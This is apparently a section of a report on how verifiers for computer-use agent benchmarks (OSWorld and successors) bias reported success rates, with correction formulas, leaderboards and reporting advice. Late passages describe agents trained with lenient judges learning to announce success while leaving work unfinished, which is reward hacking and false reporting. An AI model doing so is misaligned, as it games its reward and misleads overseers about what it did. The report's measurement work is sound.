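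Repairs also make it harder to measure progress. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's instructions had changed since the July 2025 release. If a later agent scores higher, it may be more capable, or the repaired checks may accept correct work that the old ones rejected. Rerunning the older agents on the repaired benchmark would distinguish between these, but this takes time and money, and some older models may no longer be available.

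### Reviewing accepted and rejected attempts together

The best way to find out how often the scripts are wrong would be to have people review a mix of accepted and rejected attempts without knowing what the script or any judge had decided. They would need a snapshot of the machine's final state as well as the recording. The attempts should come from both weak and strong agents, since the share of wrong rejections seems to vary between them.

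*OSReward* is a good model for labelling attempts. Three people judged each attempt independently and wrote down their reasons, and senior reviewers discussed the cases where the three disagreed. A review of the scripts should also have separate labels for broken tasks and ambiguous instructions, so that reviewers don't have to mark those cases as success or failure.

Reviewing 400 attempts would be enough to estimate roughly how often the checks are wrong when they accept or reject an attempt. If people examined 200 accepted attempts and found no failures, the share of accepted attempts that had failed would probably be below 2%. If they found that 30 of 200 rejected attempts had succeeded, the share of rejections that were wrong would probably be between 11% and 21%. At the pace of *OSReward*'s annotators, labelling those 400 attempts would take around 320 hours, plus time to inspect the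 machines.

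## How the choice of verifier changes the reported score

An agent's reported success rate depends on how often the agent really succeeds and on how often its verifier is wrong. Let p be the share of attempts that succeeded, r the verifier's recall and f its false positive rate. The verifier accepts a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures, so it reports a success rate of

```
q = p·r + (1 − p)·f
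```

VeriCUA's test on OSWorld supplies real values. By the benchmark's own checks, the agent succeeded in 44.3% of 361 attempts, or 160 of them. Sun and colleagues found that a judge with only the final screenshot accepted 75.0% of the successes and 27.9% of the failures, which gives

```
q = 0.443 × 0.750 + 0.557 × 0.279 = 0.488
```

The table does the same for the other two verifiers, then applies their error rates to a weaker and a stronger agent. Only the 44.3% column comes from real attempts. The other columns assume that the error rates stay the same.

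| Verifier | True rate 10% | True rate 44.3% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge | 33% | 49% | 66% |
| Generated script | 31% | 49% | 68% |
| VeriCUA, abstentions counted as failures | 20% | 39% | 60% |

A developer could report 39% or 49% for the same agent on the same 361 attempts, depending on the verifier. The judge's 49% is fairly close to the true rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancel. It rejected 40 successes and accepted 56 failures, so more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. If the true rate were about 53% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the two kinds of mistake would cancel and the reported rate would match the true one.

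The formula can also be written as q = f + p(r − f). An agent that never succeeded would therefore score 28% with this judge. A real improvement of 10 points would raise the reported score by only 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 for VeriCUA. If r is larger than f and both are the same for every agent, the order of the agents doesn't change, apart from chance.

### Correcting a reported score

Someone who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

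```
p = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test by correcting for the test's error rates, and the same correction works for a judge's reported success rate. It subtracts the judge's false positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the screenshot judge, this gives (0.488 − 0.279) / (0.750 − 0.279), or 44%. That necessarily matches the actual success rate, because the error rates came from the same attempts.

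Even when the error rates are exactly right, the correction more than doubles the uncertainty, because it divides by 0.471. With 361 attempts, the margin of error from chance alone is about 5 points in either direction for the reported 49% and about 11 for the corrected 44%.

A bigger problem is that error rates measured in one test may not hold in another. On ScienceBoard, where the true success rate was 23.7%, the same screenshot judge reported 33%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates from OSWorld would give 11%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score. The correction assumes that the judge accepts 75% of successes, but it accepted only 60% on ScienceBoard. The agents in both tests ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so differences in tasks and agent software were enough to make the correction inaccurate.

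Differences between agents can have the same effect. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 44.3% of the time on OSWorld, but its failures look more finished, so the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 27.9%. The judge would report 55.5%, and correcting that score with the old 27.9% rate would raise it to 58.6%. The second agent would then seem far better than the first, although they are equally good. An impossible result can reveal that the error rates don't apply to an agent. For example, a reported score of 20% would be corrected to −17%.

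A safer method is to have people label random samples of each agent's own accepted and rejected attempts. In the OSWorld test, 68% of the attempts the judge accepted had succeeded, as had 22% of those it rejected. Weighting these by the shares accepted and rejected gives 0.488 × 0.68 + 0.512 × 0.22, or 44% again. This method needs no assumption about other agents, but people have to label a new sample for every agent.

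### When the checker is too strict

State checkers that reject valid solutions pull scores the other way. If a checker never accepts a failure, f is zero and the formula shrinks to q = p·r. An audit of recorded failures gives a different quantity, the share w of rejected attempts that had really succeeded. The true rate is then

```
p = q + w·(1 − q)
```

Dong and colleagues found that 8 of 57 recorded OSWorld failures were really successes, a share (w) of about 14%. An agent with a recorded score of 40% has 60 failures in every 100 attempts. If about 8 of those are really successes, its true success rate is about 48%. At the same w, an agent with a recorded score of 85% has 15 failures, and about 2 of them would be successes, so its true rate would be about 87%.

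That comparison assumes that w is the same for both agents. Assuming instead that r is the same makes a large difference for strong agents. In the review by Cui and colleagues, the scripts accepted 202 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts and wrongly rejected 34 others, so w was 21% and r was 86%. The table applies each figure to other scores.

| Recorded score | True rate if w is always 21% | True rate if r is always 86% |
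|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 12% |
| 56% (the reviewed run) | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 84% | 93% |

The limited data fall between the two assumptions. For the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B, w was about 10%, while a constant r would imply roughly 5%. So a strict checker probably takes more points from strong agents than from weak ones, but how many more is unclear, and an audit of one agent can't establish what another agent's score should have been.

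### Full completion and partial credit

A verifier that checks several things per task needs a rule for combining the results. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that teach themselves to use new software, gives the two usual rules. Each of N tasks gets a score s between 0 and 1.

```
partial score   = 100 × (sum of all s) / N
full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N
```

The partial score is never the lower of the two. In OpenComputer, where s is the share of checks passed, the difference is large. Wei and colleagues report the first two columns below, and the third is calculated from them.

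| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4 points on full completion and by 12 on partial score. Most of the difference between those leads comes from unfinished tasks, where GPT-5.4 typically passed almost two thirds of the checks. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than EvoCUA-8B on full completion but lower on partial score. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark built around one user's personal data, reports a similar gap between full and partial credit for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 55.4% of tasks perfectly and had a rubric score of 81.8%.

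Scoring only full completion is a better measure than partial credit of whether an agent can be left to do the work, because someone who wants a reimbursement claim filed has little use for one that is 90% complete. But it gives the same score to an agent that missed one field and an agent that never opened the form. Partial credit distinguishes the two, although the score depends on how the benchmark's developers divided the task and weighted the parts.

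The scoring rule also determines how much the verifier's mistakes matter. Suppose a task has 27 checks, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly failing correct work, independently of the others. A perfect agent would lose about 1 point of its partial score, but its full-completion score would fall to 76%, because nearly a quarter of its attempts would fail at least one check. Tasks with many checks therefore need very reliable ones if the main reported score is full completion.

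### OSWorld-Pro's subgoals

Final-state checks also don't show how far an agent got before it failed. To measure this, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 305 Linux tasks into subgoals, with an average of 9.2 per task. An agent can attempt most subgoals only after completing the ones before them. A model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them.

Annotators then labeled each step of recorded attempts, noting which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced about 67,000 labels.

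GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a person, grades new agents. It reads every screenshot of an attempt in a single request. A subgoal counts as complete if the judge finds at least one step that completed it. OSWorld's scripts read only the final state, so the two methods can score an agent differently if it sets a spreadsheet cell correctly and later overwrites it.

The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that people had marked as feasible. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The benchmark also reports the share of individual subgoals completed.

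| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done | Feasible subgoals done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

Each of the four Claude models in the test finished more tasks but completed fewer subgoals than any of the three GPT-5.6 models. In the tasks they didn't finish, Opus 5 left about three fifths of the subgoals undone and Sol about a quarter, assuming those tasks had a typical number of subgoals. The differences in finished tasks are small for a test of this size, so the leading models' ranking on that measure could easily change.

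The change of measure also affects how biased the judge looks. Wang and colleagues worried that GPT-5.6 Sol might favour itself, but were reassured because it placed four other models higher on finished tasks. When models are ranked by subgoals, the judge's own family takes the top three places. This doesn't prove bias, since the GPT models may be better at getting most of the way through a task, but a second judge from another company would be a useful check. Wang and colleagues tried other companies' models while designing the judge and ran into limits on request size or the number of images.

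The judge matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, while independent human reviewers matched them on 95.6%. The headline score requires greater accuracy, because one misjudged subgoal can change the verdict on a whole task. With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, the judge would get every subgoal right on only about 57% of tasks if its mistakes were independent. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult attempts, which would make the real figure higher.

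We also can't attribute the drop from 83.4% to 75.7% to the scoring method, because OSWorld-Pro has different tasks. They use 3.45 applications on average instead of 1.34, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. MiniMax M3 falls much further, from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and does worst on the unfamiliar systems. Harder tasks are probably the main reason, at least for that model.

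### OSWorld 2.0 at its launch

*OSWorld 2.0* returns to checking the final state, using about 27 checkpoints per task that the agent can reach in any order. In the launch tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions that needed a model. The paper treats full completion as the primary metric and reports the partial score beside it. These were the June 2026 results for the three agents that could send several actions at once.

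| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score, but Opus finished more tasks. In the developers' analysis by task length, no agent finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores on long tasks stayed high.

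The score also depends on how the agent acts. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send only one action at a time, its partial score fell from 54.8% to 49.3% and its full-completion score from 20.6% to 18.5%. With 108 tasks, a 2-point difference in full completion is only about two tasks.

### Scores in late 2026

On the older OSWorld-Verified, the leading agents now pass most tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the benchmark team's own results, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Among models that work without an accessibility tree or code, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%, each in a single run limited to 100 steps. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, a score Alibaba measured itself.

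These are average scores, and some of the benchmark's scripts give partial credit, so they are close to full-completion rates but not identical. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent that scored 86.2% from screenshots alone, reports a Chrome total of 40.6 out of 46 tasks. The difference between 86.0% and 86.2% is less than one task in 360.

The top agent's score of 90.2% also limits how strict the scripts can have been. They accepted only 86% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's valid solutions, and at that rate even a perfect agent would score only 86%. They must therefore have accepted at least 90% of the top agent's valid solutions, unless they also accepted some of its failures.

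Results on OSWorld 2.0 are harder to track. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official list had not changed since June 25, so most later results come from the companies that make the agents. The table shows a selection from Steel.dev's list in late November, which did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2, released that month.

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran it |
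|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, on the offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |

All the figures between 65% and 78% are partial scores. Since launch, the best partial score has risen from 54.8% to 77.9%, and the best full-completion score from 20.6% to 41.7%, or to 32.0% without Anthropic's modified run. Comparing 77.9% with 20.6% mixes the two measures and makes agents seem almost four times as good after a few months. Agents have still improved considerably, but even the best leave most of these tasks unfinished.

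When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who sees only the percentage could easily mistake 72.6% for the share of tasks completed.

The choice of metric also changes the ranking and can change which system comes first. Simular Sai is 6 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but nearly 4 points behind on full completion. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that score separates them better, while Epoch AI charts full completion.

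The same model can have several scores on the same metric. Claude Opus 5's partial score is 68.3% in Snorkel AI's run, 70.2% in OpenAI's table for the offline subset, and 70.6% in Anthropic's average of five runs. It is 75.4% in the comparison that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1, which Vellum reproduces. Its full completion score is 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run and 39.6% in Anthropic's later comparison. These differences of 7 to 8 points may come from the changed tasks, the grading, the agent's set-up or chance, and the published numbers don't separate these causes. They are larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring systems in the table.

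### What a lenient verifier puts into the training data

When verdicts are used to select training examples, the most important measure is the share of accepted attempts that are actually failures. This share is (1 − p)·f / q, so it depends on the agent as well as the verifier. The counts below are calculated from the rates Sun and colleagues published.

| Attempts accepted | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
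|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, successes | 120 | 125 | 114 |
| OSWorld, failures | 56 | 52 | 28 |
| ScienceBoard, successes | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| ScienceBoard, failures | 32 | 28 | 7 |

About a third of the examples the screenshot judge selected on OSWorld were failures, as were more than half of those it selected on ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded less often. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA selected just as many successes as the screenshot judge and 25 fewer failures. The true share of failures on OSWorld may be lower, because the benchmark's checks wrongly marked some of the selected attempts as failures.

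With the judge's error rates from OSWorld, 77% of the accepted attempts would be failures if the agent's true success rate were 10%, compared with 9% if it were 80%. With a lenient verifier, accepted attempts are therefore least reliable when the agent is weak or the software is new to it, which is also when developers most need good examples.

A model trained to imitate these examples learns whatever the failed attempts had in common. Most attempts that a screenshot judge wrongly accepts look finished, so the model could learn to type 450 into B7, announce success and leave the file unsaved. Some examples do less harm than others, since a failed attempt may contain many correct steps before its one mistake.

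Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the agent learns to do whatever earns a reward. With the screenshot judge, a real success earns a reward 75% of the time. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of unfinished work, that work earns a reward 100% of the time, usually for less effort. The average false positive rate of 27.9% doesn't show this, because it combines failures the judge always catches with failures it never catches. As the agent produces more of the second kind, the false positive rate rises, and so does the score if developers measure progress with the same judge.

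A strict verifier has a milder effect. It throws away valid but unusual solutions, so the agent sees fewer ways of doing a task.

Sun and colleagues didn't train an agent on the selected data, so their results show how many bad examples each verifier lets through but not how those examples affect an agent trained on them. The closest desktop evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who got a better agent with the more accurate of two verifiers. But that verifier also recognized more successes, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rejecting failures. A clearer test would be to train copies of one agent on datasets with the same number of true successes but different shares of false ones, then evaluate the agents with tested state checkers.

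### What a report should disclose

Two scores are comparable only if a reader can rule out the differences described above. The most basic detail to report is the task set, including the release, any subset and any changes. For example, OSWorld 2.0's offline subset from August 2026 has 82 tasks instead of 108. Reports should also explain how they handle attempts that break. *RSIAgent* counts a task as zero because its set-up failed, which can lower its score on the offline subset by up to 1.2 points.

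The conditions the agent runs under matter as much. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a system for long tasks on OSWorld 2.0, reports giving its agent shell commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, while most of the official baselines use only the graphical interface. The step limit and the number of runs also matter. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three runs will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the mean.

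A report should state the verifier's type, what it can inspect and, if it uses a model, the exact model and prompt. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same Qwen model acts as the agent, answers the benchmark's grading questions and plays the simulated user. Model grading accounts for only about an eighth of OSWorld 2.0's total score, but when a task counts only if it is fully completed, a single model-graded checkpoint can decide whether it passes.

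The report should also give the verifier's recall and false positive rate, measured against human labels on the same agent's attempts, and the number of attempts checked. It has to explain how it counts abstentions. VeriCUA's verdicts on OSWorld give a success rate of 39%, or about 50% if we leave out the attempts on which it abstained.

When tasks have several checks, a report should give both the full-completion rate and the partial score, and label each. Dong and colleagues also ask for the date, the prices and the cost per verified success. At OSWorld 2.0's launch prices, a completed task cost about $350 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $200 with GPT-5.5. A lenient verifier also makes the cost per success look lower. If it reports a 33% success rate for an agent that completes only 10% of tasks, each success appears to cost less than a third of its true cost.

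Dong and colleagues recommend publishing recordings of the attempts too, with screenshots, tool outputs and timestamps. If developers also keep the final state of each machine, other people can run a different verifier on the same attempts and find out how much of a score comes from the agent rather than the verifier.
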